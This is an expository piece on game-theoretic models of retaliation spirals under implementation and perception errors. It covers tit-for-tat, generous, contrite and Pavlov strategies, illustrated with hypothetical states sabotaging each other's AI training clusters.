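# Retaliation spirals under noise and misattribution: the formal models and what they imply for AI rivals

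## Retaliation between rivals and the errors that distort it

A retaliation spiral is a run of hostile acts between two rivals in which each act is a response to the one before. In deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate so that a rival who thinks ahead will not attack. Retaliation spirals and deterrence both depend on the victim knowing that it was attacked and by whom. Political scientists, economists and biologists have studied what happens when that knowledge is poor, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

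Suppose two states, A and B, each run a large AI project, and the cluster of processors training A's next model fails. The cause may be an ordinary hardware fault. An intelligence unit from B may have accidentally broken something while in the network to read files. B may have sabotaged the cluster on purpose, or a third state may have done so. A must decide what it believes happened and how to respond, and B must then interpret that response. Such incidents would become a consequence of policy under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects.

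If A never retaliates, B can sabotage it without consequence. But if A retaliates after every failure, it will eventually punish B for an accident, such as a broken cooling pump. B, knowing it is innocent, may treat the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliate in turn. Whether a policy of retaliation prevents attacks or lets an error start an exchange that neither side wanted depends largely on what the two sides want, and game theorists have two standard models of that.

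### Two games

The first is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side either leaves the other's project alone ("cooperates", C) or sabotages it ("defects", D). Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 is the temptation to attack a rival who holds still, R = 3 the reward for mutual peace, P = 1 the punishment when both attack, and S = 0 the "sucker's payoff" for holding still under attack. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use these numbers and require that T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition, here 6 against 5, means that two sides do better by keeping the peace than by taking turns attacking each other.

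A does better by sabotaging B whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B sabotages A. The same is true for B, so two sides that meet once and reason correctly will both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

The second picture is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) model it with a payoff of 1 for peace and 0 for mutual conflict.

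| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −l, g |
| A defects | g, −l | 0, 0 |

Here g is the first-strike advantage, what a side gets by attacking a peaceful rival, and l is the second-strike disadvantage, what it loses if the rival attacks first. The game requires g < 1, so that a side that expects peace does best to keep it, and l > 0, so that a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well.

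Even when every player prefers peace, one may attack out of fear that another will. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives several reasons for such fear in a stag hunt. Another hunter may not understand the situation, may impulsively chase a passing rabbit, or may doubt someone else in the party. Voicing that doubt makes the problem worse because it gives the others a reason to expect a desertion. Jervis also argues that the fear is stronger when a state is more vulnerable. A state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. If A keeps a copy of its training run at a second site, its l is small and it can wait for the engineers' report.

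Governments have drawn up tables like these, sometimes badly. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, and favoured building without considering the case in which neither did.

The main difference between the tables is whether a side would rather attack a peaceful rival or live alongside it, and A's best approach depends on which B prefers. If B's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless or worse, because B gets its 5 by attacking a passive A. B will hold back only if it expects to suffer for the attack later. If B's payoffs are those of the assurance game, B would attack a peaceful A only out of fear. A then does best by showing that it is peaceful, while a threat, or the preparations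 that make a threat believable, may add to B's fear.

A cannot observe B's payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this uncertainty by making each side either a "normal" type with assurance-game payoffs or a "bad" type that always attacks, much as a player of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma would. Mistrust, μ0, is the prior probability each side assigns to its rival being bad. Uncertainty about the rival's type is the formal core of the spiral model, in which fear can drive two states into a conflict that both would rather avoid.

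### Repetition and the discount factor

A player can punish a rival's move only in a later round, so models of retaliation repeat the game. They weight future payoffs with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 today, 2.7 in the next round and 2.43 in the one after, and the infinite series adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

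Suppose A keeps the peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma until B attacks, then attacks in every later round. With δ = 0.9, B gets a discounted total of 30 if it keeps the peace. If B attacks at once and goes on attacking, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14, so the threat deters B. With δ = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 for peace and 5.25 for attack, and the same threat fails. A government that expects the AI race to be over within months would have a low δ in this sense, however patient it is about other things.

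Boerlijst and colleagues give the weight a second interpretation, as a constant probability w of another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), or ten when w = 0.9. The sums above are the same with w in place of δ.

Repetition also brings the two games closer together, as Jervis points out. Suppose each side commits at the start either to attacking in every round or to staying peaceful until attacked. With δ = 0.9, two peaceful sides get 30 each, and two constant attackers get 10 each. If a constant attacker faces a peaceful side, the attacker gets 14 and the other side gets 9. So a side does best to be peaceful if its rival is (30 against 14) and to attack if its rival attacks (10 against 9). Patience and the prospect of a reply have thus given the game the structure of the assurance game. But this calculation assumes that both sides know, after each round, who did what.

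### How much an alarm proves

A's engineers do not see B's action. They see evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, lump together as one "signal" everything a victim knows about the origin of an attack, such as which systems it hit, where the servers stood, and the language and style of the malicious code. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a signal deserves. If p is the probability of an attack before the evidence comes in, d the probability that a real attack raises an alarm, and π the probability that an alarm goes off when nobody attacked, then

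probability of an attack, given an alarm = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·π).

Suppose, hypothetically, that somebody sabotages the cluster in one month out of 100, and that A's monitors catch 90 percent of attacks but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. Over 1,000 months, the monitors catch 9 of the 10 attacks and raise about 50 false alarms in the other 990 months. Only about 15 percent of alarms are therefore real. Most alarms are false even though the detector is fairly good, because attacks are rare.

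If p rises to 20 percent and the detector stays the same, the probability that an alarm means an attack becomes 82 percent. The forensic evidence has not changed, only A's prior expectations. Baliga and colleagues conclude more generally that blame depends on both the evidence and how the victim expects each suspect to behave, whereas the policy literature mostly treats attribution as a technical problem.

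The rule applies to B's character as well as to the incident. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version a normal rival that means to keep the peace never attacks, a bad one always does, and no attack goes unnoticed. A's mistrust after one alarm is then

μ1 = μ0 / (μ0 + (1 − μ0)·π).

With μ0 at 1 percent and π at 5 percent, one alarm raises A's mistrust to about 17 percent. A second, independent alarm would raise it to about 80 percent, even if both were false.

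Acemoglu and Wolitzky say little is known about how large π is in real conflicts. They can only speculate that it is higher where military actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations. Sabotaging a training cluster would be such an operation.

### The kinds of error

Noise is any random gap between what a side intends and what it does, or between what it does and what the other side observes. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, trace this distinction to Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), who separated problems of control from problems of perception.

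In an implementation error, a side carries out a hostile act that it did not intend, and both sides can see that the act took place. Herrera and Kydd's example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war in 1999, which killed 3 people and injured 20. The United States said it had used an outdated map and had meant to hit a building of the Serbian regime. Nobody disputed that the bombing had happened, but China had to take the United States' word that it was a mistake. The case therefore fits the models imperfectly, since they usually let both sides recognise the mistake afterwards. In the running example, the implementation error occurs when B's intelligence unit comes to read files and breaks the cluster.

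A perception error leaves the two sides with different beliefs about what happened. One side acts peacefully and the other believes it attacked, or the reverse. Baliga and colleagues classify the victim's mistakes using a "null signal", the evidence a victim sees when nothing unusual appears to have happened. They define three types of mistake, each of which has a real example.

A false alarm occurs when the victim perceives an attack that did not happen; π is its probability in the formulas above. For example, before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like a Russian attempt to hack its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate such an attack.

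Detection failure is the opposite case, in which an attack takes place and the victim does not notice. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. (The last of these suspicions blurs the category a little, because to suspect a saboteur at home is already to perceive an attack and to blame the wrong party for it.)

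In a misidentification, the wrong party is blamed for a real attack. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

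Misattribution is the general word for blaming a rival for something it did not do, whether through a false alarm or a misidentification. The possible errors in the running example depend on the true cause and on A's conclusion:

| What happened to A's cluster | A concludes "a fault" | A concludes "B attacked" |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Correct | False alarm |
| B's spies broke it by accident | Implementation error, which A then fails to detect | Implementation error: right about the act, wrong about the intent |
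| B sabotaged it | Detection failure | Correct |
| A third state sabotaged it | Detection failure | Misidentification |

Two sides can also agree on what happened and still disagree about which act counts as the attack. Herrera and Kydd give the example of 1914. The order of events is not seriously disputed, but the Allies dated the start of the war from Germany's invasion of Belgium and the Germans from Russia's mobilisation. If B's spies were in A's network and damaged nothing, B may regard the intrusion as ordinary espionage and A may regard it as the first move of an attack.

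Herrera and Kydd complain that researchers have studied both errors of control and errors of perception without always noticing that a remedy for one may not work for the other.

### Who sees the evidence

A public signal is evidence that both sides see, while a private signal reaches only the supposed victim. A public signal can be just as wrong as a private one.

Suppose the cluster failed because of a fault, but A's monitors wrongly point to B. If the finding came from a monitoring body that reports to both governments, B knows why A suspects it and can recognise A's retaliation as a response to a mistaken alarm. If A keeps the finding classified, the retaliation looks unprovoked to B. B may then retaliate, and A, which does not know that its first alarm was false, will count this as a second unprovoked attack, though each side has reasoned sensibly from what it saw.

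Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the term "misunderstanding" for a situation in which a side is unsure what its rival has perceived or how far its rival still trusts it. They also observe that the older literature on cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma concentrated on public signals, so a side could misread an act but always knew how its rival saw the past. Herrera and Kydd similarly criticize formal theories of cooperation for assuming, usually implicitly, that both players know the same history.

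### Notation

Notation varies between papers in this field. Baliga and colleagues, for instance, use π with indices for the probability of every possible signal, whereas Acemoglu and Wolitzky use it only for the probability that the other side takes a peaceful act as hostile. The table uses the narrower meaning and also includes q, a symbol for a strategy that forgives some attacks.

| Symbol | Meaning |
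|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | Payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| g, l | First-strike advantage and second-strike disadvantage in the assurance game |
| δ | Discount factor: the weight on the next round relative to the present one |
| p | Probability of an attack before any evidence |
| π | Probability of a false alarm when nobody attacked |
| μ0, μ1 | Mistrust before any evidence, and after one alarm |
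| q | Share of apparent attacks that a generous side lets pass without reply |

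## Tit-for-tat when a move misfires or is misread

Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule for retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other side's previous move. If A follows it, A leaves B's project alone until B sabotages A's, answers each act of sabotage with one of its own, and stops as soon as B stops. The rule became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Axelrod ran and then analysed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In both, every program had a perfect record of its opponent's moves.

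### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for his first tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in a game, and two that always attacked would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points per game.

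A player using tit-for-tat never attacks more often than its opponent, so it cannot outscore that opponent in any single game, but it won Axelrod's tournament with the highest total across all its games. Axelrod attributes this partly to its being "nice", his word for never attacking first. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Tit-for-tat also retaliates immediately, returns to cooperation after a single reply, and is simple enough for an opponent to recognise and adapt to.

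The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants had all received Axelrod's analysis of the first, and games now ended at random, so nobody could plan an attack for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-two-tats, which attacks only after two attacks in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, where one opponent attacked every other round without ever triggering retaliation. Axelrod (2000) recalls in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that an overly severe program, which attacked forever after its opponent's first attack, came 52nd, last among the 39 nice entries.

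These victories depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod proved that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, returned to the question with a much larger collection of programs. According to *A new preprint* (2025), the post announcing their work, tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of Axelrod's second-round entries came 16th. Almost all of the programs above it had been trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. The case for tit-for-tat as a deterrent, however, follows from the payoffs and does not depend on the tournaments.

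### When tit-for-tat deters

Suppose A follows tit-for-tat, B knows this, and both see every move correctly. A's next move depends only on B's last one, so, as Axelrod shows, B needs to consider only two ways of attacking, in every round or in every other round. If neither is better for B than staying peaceful, no other plan is.

As in the earlier sums, peace is worth R/(1 − δ) to B and constant attack T + δP/(1 − δ), so peace is at least as good when

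δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If B attacks in every other round, it gets T, then S while A replies, then T again, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Peace is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat deters B if δ is at least the larger of these two numbers. With the standard payoffs they are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, peace is worth 7.5 to B and constant attack 6.5, but attacking every other round is worth 7.8. B would sabotage A, accept one retaliation, and then sabotage A again. The threat of permanent retaliation deters B whenever δ is at least 1/2, because A would never return to peace and B could not repeat this cycle.

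δ depends on how long a round lasts. Axelrod suggests that between nations, a round is the time one side needs to observe a change in the other's behaviour and act on it. Slow forensic work therefore weakens the deterrent. Suppose the race between A and B has a 5 percent chance of ending in any month, and neither side discounts the future for any other reason. If A can reply within a month, δ is 0.95. If A needs eight months to work out who sabotaged its cluster and prepare a reply, δ is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and the threat narrowly fails to deter.

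### One error

Suppose both sides follow tit-for-tat, with δ well above 2/3, and the only implementation error comes in round 2, when B's spies break A's cluster by accident.

| Round | A | B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | D (accident) | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, A retaliates for the accident, while B cooperates because A cooperated in round 2. In round 4, B retaliates in turn, while A goes back to cooperating. The two take turns attacking until another error occurs, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Axelrod calls this an echo and credits Molander (1985) with the point that it can continue indefinitely.

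A misread move has the same effect on later rounds as a misfired one. If B had left the cluster alone in round 2 but A's monitors had raised a false alarm, both sides would have received 3 in that round. A would still have attacked in round 3, and the rest of the table would be unchanged. It also makes no difference whether B knows about its own mistake, because tit-for-tat responds only to the rival's last move. A contrite strategy would need that information, and Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, complain that definitions of a misfired move often don't specify whether the player knows about it.

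Axelrod's first tournament produced such echoes without any noise. One entry, JOSS, played tit-for-tat but attacked 10 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated. In one of its games against tit-for-tat, JOSS made an unprovoked attack in round 6, and the two programs began taking turns attacking. Another unprovoked attack in round 25 started a second echo on the turns when each program had still been cooperating, so both attacked in every round from then on. They finished with 241 and 236 points, while steady cooperation would have given them 600 each.

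Carrying out its threat can leave A worse off. If A lets the accident in round 2 pass, B cooperates in round 3 and both return to 3 points a round. If A retaliates, its payoffs from round 3 onward alternate between 5 and 0. B faced the same choice when it considered attacking every other round, so the threshold is the same. With δ above 2/3, A does better to let the attack pass, provided that B really is following tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.9, retaliation is worth 26.3 to A and restraint 30. But if B expects A to reason this way every time, the threat of retaliation no longer deters B from attacking.

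### The long run

Suppose next that errors keep happening. In each round, each side's intended move has a small probability e of turning into its opposite, independently of the other side's. An intended attack can fail, and a peaceful move can become an attack. If the two sides are taking turns attacking and the intended attack fails, both cooperate and peace returns. If the side that meant to cooperate attacks by accident, both attack and keep attacking until another error occurs.

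This process is a Markov chain, a system that moves among a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The states here are the four joint outcomes. With e at 1 percent, the chances of moving from one to another are as follows, with A's move listed first.

| This round | Next: C, C | Next: C, D | Next: D, C | Next: D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
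| C, D | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| D, C | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| D, D | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

Each row of the table adds up to 100 percent because one of the four outcomes must come next. Each column also adds up to 100 percent, so if all four outcomes have a probability of 1/4 in this round, each has a probability of 1/4 in the next round too. For example, the probability of mutual cooperation in the next round is 1/4 times the sum of the first column, which is 1/4. Because every entry in the table is above zero, the probabilities all approach 1/4 over many rounds, whatever the starting point.

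The same holds for any error rate e above zero and below 100 percent. Each column contains (1 − e)², e(1 − e) twice and e², which add up to 1, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time in the long run. Each side cooperates in half the rounds, and the average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed a coin in every round.

A lower error rate doesn't reduce the share of time spent in conflict, because it takes an error to end a conflict as well as to start one. With e at 1 percent, the chance that at least one side errs in a given round is 1.99 percent, so peace lasts about 50 rounds on average before an error ends it. Conflict lasts about 150, because an error during the alternation is as likely to lead to mutual attack as to peace. With e at 0.1 percent, the averages are about 500 rounds of peace and 1,500 of conflict. Spirals start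 a tenth as often but last ten times as long, so conflict still takes up three quarters of the time.

### What the result depends on

The equal shares require errors to be equally likely in both directions. Suppose all errors are of perception, and both sides have the monitors from the earlier example, which miss 10 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of peaceful rounds. Each side then answers a peaceful move with an attack 5 percent of the time, and an attack with a peaceful move 10 percent of the time. In the long run, each side cooperates two thirds of the time, and the average payoff is 2.56. If the monitors caught every real attack but raised as many false alarms as before, A and B would end up attacking each other in every round, with a payoff of 1, because no missed attack would ever interrupt the retaliation. Better detection therefore lowers the payoffs of two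 peaceful sides that both follow tit-for-tat, although it makes exploitation harder for a rival that isn't peaceful.

The outcome also depends on timing. In the model both sides move at once, so after one accidental attack they strike each other in alternate rounds. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, points out that if they take turns moving, one accidental attack leads to uninterrupted mutual punishment. B attacks by accident, A copies it, B copies A, and there is no peaceful move left to copy. The payoff is then 1 a round instead of 2.5. If both sides still move at once, adding a fixed delay before each reply spaces the attacks out but doesn't stop them.

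The model also allows only two moves, so no retaliation can be milder than the act it answers, though Axelrod thought a slightly smaller response would often be more stable. It also treats the sides as equally able to retaliate. If B could not strike back, A would punish B's accident for one round and the retaliation would end. Finally, the model assumes both sides stick to plain tit-for-tat, although they could let some attacks pass or accept punishment for their own mistakes.

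Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive any given move, and to his surprise tit-for-tat won again. It often fell into long alternations, but another misperception could end them, whereas less forgiving programs seldom recovered. This result is consistent with the Markov chain, because tit-for-tat can lose many points to errors and still come first when most other programs handle errors badly. Games of 200 rounds are also too short for the long-run average to apply in full.

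### A short rivalry that starts in peace

How quickly two sides approach the long-run average depends on the error rate. A's move in round n copies B's move in the round before, which copied A's in the round before that, and so on back to the peaceful intention in round 1. The move is peaceful if an even number of errors, counting zero, occurred along the way. The probability of that is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2,

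which starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2. The average payoff per round, from the first round onwards, works out as follows.

| Length of the rivalry | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.94 | 2.99 |
| 50 rounds | 2.77 | 2.97 |
| 200 rounds | 2.46 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Endless | 2.25 | 2.25 |

So a lower error rate helps a great deal over any realistic number of rounds, even though it doesn't change the average over an endless game. The endless game is therefore a poor approximation to a short game between two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating and rarely make errors. Over eight rounds with a 1 percent error rate, they average 2.95 points a round. Neill, citing work by Kraines and Kraines, nevertheless treats the endless game as a close approximation even to games of four or eight rounds.

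Discounting has a similar effect. With δ = 0.9 and a 1 percent error rate, each side's total discounted payoff is about 29, compared with 30 without errors. If δ is the chance of another round, the deterrence threshold of 2/3 means an expected three rounds, while the first error comes after about 50 on average. A rivalry of ten or twenty rounds is therefore long enough for tit-for-tat to deter and probably too short for errors to do much damage. But the margin shrinks quickly as worse evidence raises the error rate. The chance that neither side makes an error in ten rounds is 82 percent at a 1 percent error rate, but only 36 percent at 5 percent.

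## Generous and contrite strategies

Two changes to tit-for-tat can stop the cycle of retaliation that follows an error. Under generous tit-for-tat, A lets some attacks go unanswered, while contrite tit-for-tat has B accept punishment for its own mistake without retaliating.

### Letting some attacks pass

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after every peaceful move. After an attack it cooperates with probability q and retaliates with probability 1 − q. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage noise does to tit-for-tat, and that a player can add it without inviting exploitation. For players who don't discount the future, the largest safe rate is

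q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the standard payoffs the first term is 1/3 and the second 1/2, so A can safely forgive one attack in three.

Each term is the highest q at which B gains nothing from one pattern of attack. Suppose B attacks every other round. A always cooperates after a peaceful round, so each attack gives B the full temptation payoff T. In the round after an attack, B cooperates and gets R if A forgives or S if A retaliates. Over two rounds B expects T + qR + (1 − q)S, compared with 2R for keeping the peace, so B gains nothing by attacking as long as q is no higher than the first term. If B instead attacks every round, A cooperates in a share q of them, and B averages qT + (1 − q)P, which is no better than R as long as q is no higher than the second term.

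The next table gives the average payoff per round when q is too high, and when it isn't. Peace would give each side 3.

| Share forgiven (q) | B attacks every other round: B gets | B attacks every round: B gets | A gets, if B picks its best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 (B keeps the peace) |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 (B gains nothing by attacking) |
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
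| 0.8 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Slightly too much forgiveness encourages intermittent sabotage, and far too much encourages constant sabotage. At q = 1/2, a saboteur that attacks every other month gains only a quarter of a point a round, but A loses a full point.

Discounting lowers the limit on forgiveness, which with the standard payoffs becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). This is 26 percent at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3. At δ = 2/3, plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection, so a state in that position cannot forgive any defections without losing deterrence.

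Now suppose both sides use q = 1/3 and each intended move misfires 1 percent of the time. A side cooperates with probability 0.99 after a peaceful move and about 0.337 after an attack. If x is the long-run share of peaceful moves, then x = 0.99x + 0.337(1 − x), so x is about 0.97, compared with 0.5 under plain tit-for-tat. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.97. Cooperation is higher because each attack now draws a reply only two times in three, so an error leads to three attacks on average, counting the error itself. Lowering the error rate also increases long-run cooperation, which it doesn't do under plain tit-for-tat. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, both sides cooperate 99.7 percent of the time.

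Generosity also helps with false alarms, because A can forgive apparent attacks without knowing which are real. But attacks that A's monitors miss already go unpunished, which lowers the safe limit on deliberate forgiveness. If the monitors miss 10 percent of attacks and have a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the limit falls from 33 to 23 percent. Two sides that forgive 23 percent of the time cooperate in 89 percent of rounds and average a payoff of 2.88, compared with two thirds of rounds and 2.56 under plain tit-for-tat.

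Generosity also makes the threat to retaliate easier to believe. Under plain tit-for-tat, A would rather not punish B's accident, because B will retaliate in turn. If B forgives a third of attacks, retaliating once gains A 2 points now but carries a 2/3 chance of losing 3 points in the next round. For a patient A, the gain equals the expected loss, so A loses nothing on average by carrying out the threat.

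The forgiveness has to be unpredictable. Tit-for-two-tats ignores every isolated attack, so an opponent that attacks every other round averages 4 points per round against it. A government that announced it would overlook the first incident in any series could be exploited in the same way.

Generosity is also a poor way to start cooperation among aggressors. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, generous tit-for-tat does badly in a population of constant attackers and can thrive only after a stricter strategy has reduced their numbers. The philosopher Grim reports that it eventually beats plain tit-for-tat in the ecological model of Nowak and Sigmund (1992), where successful strategies grow in number and random errors occur.

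### Standing and contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat treats a punishment differently from an attack. It relies on "standing", an idea that Boerlijst and colleagues credit to Sugden (1986) and that Boyd (1989) also used. Each side is in good or bad standing after every round. A side that cooperates is in good standing. A side that attacks keeps its good standing only if its rival was in bad standing, because the attack then counts as a legitimate punishment.

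The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its rival is in bad standing. If B's spies accidentally break A's cluster in round 2, and both sides know it, play goes as follows.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good |
| 2 | C | D (accident) | 0, 5 | A good, B bad |
| 3 | D (punishment) | C (accepts it) | 5, 0 | Both good |
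| 4 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both good |

B doesn't retaliate in round 4 because A was entitled to punish B. Each side loses one point because of the accident, getting 5 over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6. With 1 percent implementation errors, the long-run average is about 2.98, slightly better than with generosity.

Contrition doesn't weaken deterrence. Contrite tit-for-tat still punishes every deliberate attack, so the threshold for δ is 2/3, the same as for plain tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues tested the rule in simulated populations with a small rate of implementation error. The populations started with constant attackers, and random new strategies were added over time. Contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it prevailed at the end of 79 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was 5.5, and 71 of 100 when it was 3.5.

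### When the accused did nothing

These results depend on both sides agreeing about who attacked. Boerlijst and colleagues also traced what happens after an error of perception. Suppose the cluster fails in round 2 because of a hardware fault, and A wrongly concludes that B sabotaged it.

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | B attacked without cause | Both sides kept the peace |
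| 3 | D | C | A punished B, and B accepted | A attacked without cause |
| 4 | C | D | B attacked again without cause | B punished A, and A accepted |
| 5 | D | C | A punished B, and B accepted | A attacked again without cause |

B knows that it did nothing, so it retaliates in round 4, when A thinks the matter is settled. Whenever one side makes a peaceful move because it thinks the matter is settled, the other takes the move as an admission of guilt. The two sides fall into the same echo of retaliation as plain tit-for-tat players.

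Contrite tit-for-tat is no better than plain tit-for-tat when the only errors are misreadings of the rival's moves. A side that never attacks by accident never thinks itself in bad standing, so it attacks exactly when it believes its rival has just attacked, as a plain tit-for-tat player would.

So contrition helps when B committed the sabotage by accident, but not when A wrongly blames B. It also fails if B's spies broke the cluster without noticing, because B then thinks it is innocent. Even when B knows it is at fault, it has to accept the punishment in a way that A can recognise, which is hard if both the intrusion and the punishment are covert.

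If both sides based standing on a public signal, such as the reports of a shared monitoring body, B would accept one punishment for an attack it hadn't made, and peace would return. But B would lose 3 points and A would gain 2, so A would have a reason to tamper with the monitors and B would have a reason to reject their findings.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, keeps its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates when both sides made the same move in the previous round and attacks when they made different moves.

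If one Pavlov player, B, accidentally attacks another, A, then A gets 0 and switches to attack, while B gets 5 and attacks again. Both now get 1, so both switch and peace returns. A false alarm takes one round longer to repair. A wrongly attacks B in the next round, and one round of mutual conflict follows before they make peace. Neither side has to establish who was at fault, because both can see that their moves differed, whatever the cause. With a 1 percent rate of either kind of error, two Pavlov players average 2.95.

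Pavlov's weakness is deterrence. If B deliberately attacks a Pavlov player and then fights for one round, it gets 5 + 1, the same as for two rounds of peace. With any discounting, attacking is better for B. Boerlijst and colleagues give the general condition for Pavlov to be stable as T + δP < R + δR, which the standard payoffs can't satisfy for any δ below 1. Against a rival that attacks in every round, Pavlov returns to cooperation every other round and averages 0.5, while the attacker averages 3. Pavlov is also dangerous to a rival that never hits back, because it gets 5 after one accidental attack and so keeps attacking.

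Neill shows that when the sides move in turn rather than at once, one error sends two Pavlov players into a repeating six-turn cycle of attacks and peaceful moves. Implementation errors don't trap contrite tit-for-tat players in such a cycle. In Boerlijst and colleagues' simulations of the alternating game, every population settled on contrite tit-for-tat or on mixtures of similar strategies. States that investigate an incident before they reply are arguably closer to taking turns than to moving at once.

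### Longer memory

All-or-none strategies extend Pavlov's method to a longer memory. They cooperate only if the two sides' moves matched in each of the last K rounds, and Pavlov is the case K = 1. With a larger K, a mismatch leads to K rounds of mutual conflict before cooperation resumes, so an attacker loses more. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) describes these rules as cooperative with each other, able to correct errors and ready to retaliate, and says this combination lets them dominate in evolutionary competition.

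The extra deterrence makes each error reduce payoffs more. With the standard payoffs, K = 2 deters a rival whose δ is at least 0.62, and K = 3 deters one whose δ is at least 0.54. At a 1 percent error rate, the average payoff falls from 2.95 for K = 1 to 2.91 for K = 2 and 2.88 for K = 3. Boerlijst and colleagues designed a rule called Prudent Pavlov that gets the effect of K = 2 while looking back only one round. It does this by marking its own attacks with one of two internal tags. It recovers from both misfired and misread moves, and a constant attacker can exploit it only every third round.

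A generous player with a longer memory can also spread its retaliation over several rounds. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) worked out which strategies sustain full cooperation when a player reacts to its rival's last n moves. They mostly use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c to give the other side a larger benefit b. With one round of memory, the largest safe forgiveness rate is 1 − c/b, which both terms of the formula for q equal in this game. If the player counts the attacks in the last n rounds, each attack must lower the player's probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb).

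When c/b = 1/3, a player that remembers one round must answer an attack with probability 1/3. A player that remembers two rounds can answer with probability 1/6, but must use that probability in each of the next two rounds, so the expected retaliation is the same. A longer memory of this kind therefore makes each reply less likely without allowing more forgiveness overall, and two such players suffer as many hostile acts per error as two players with one-round memory.

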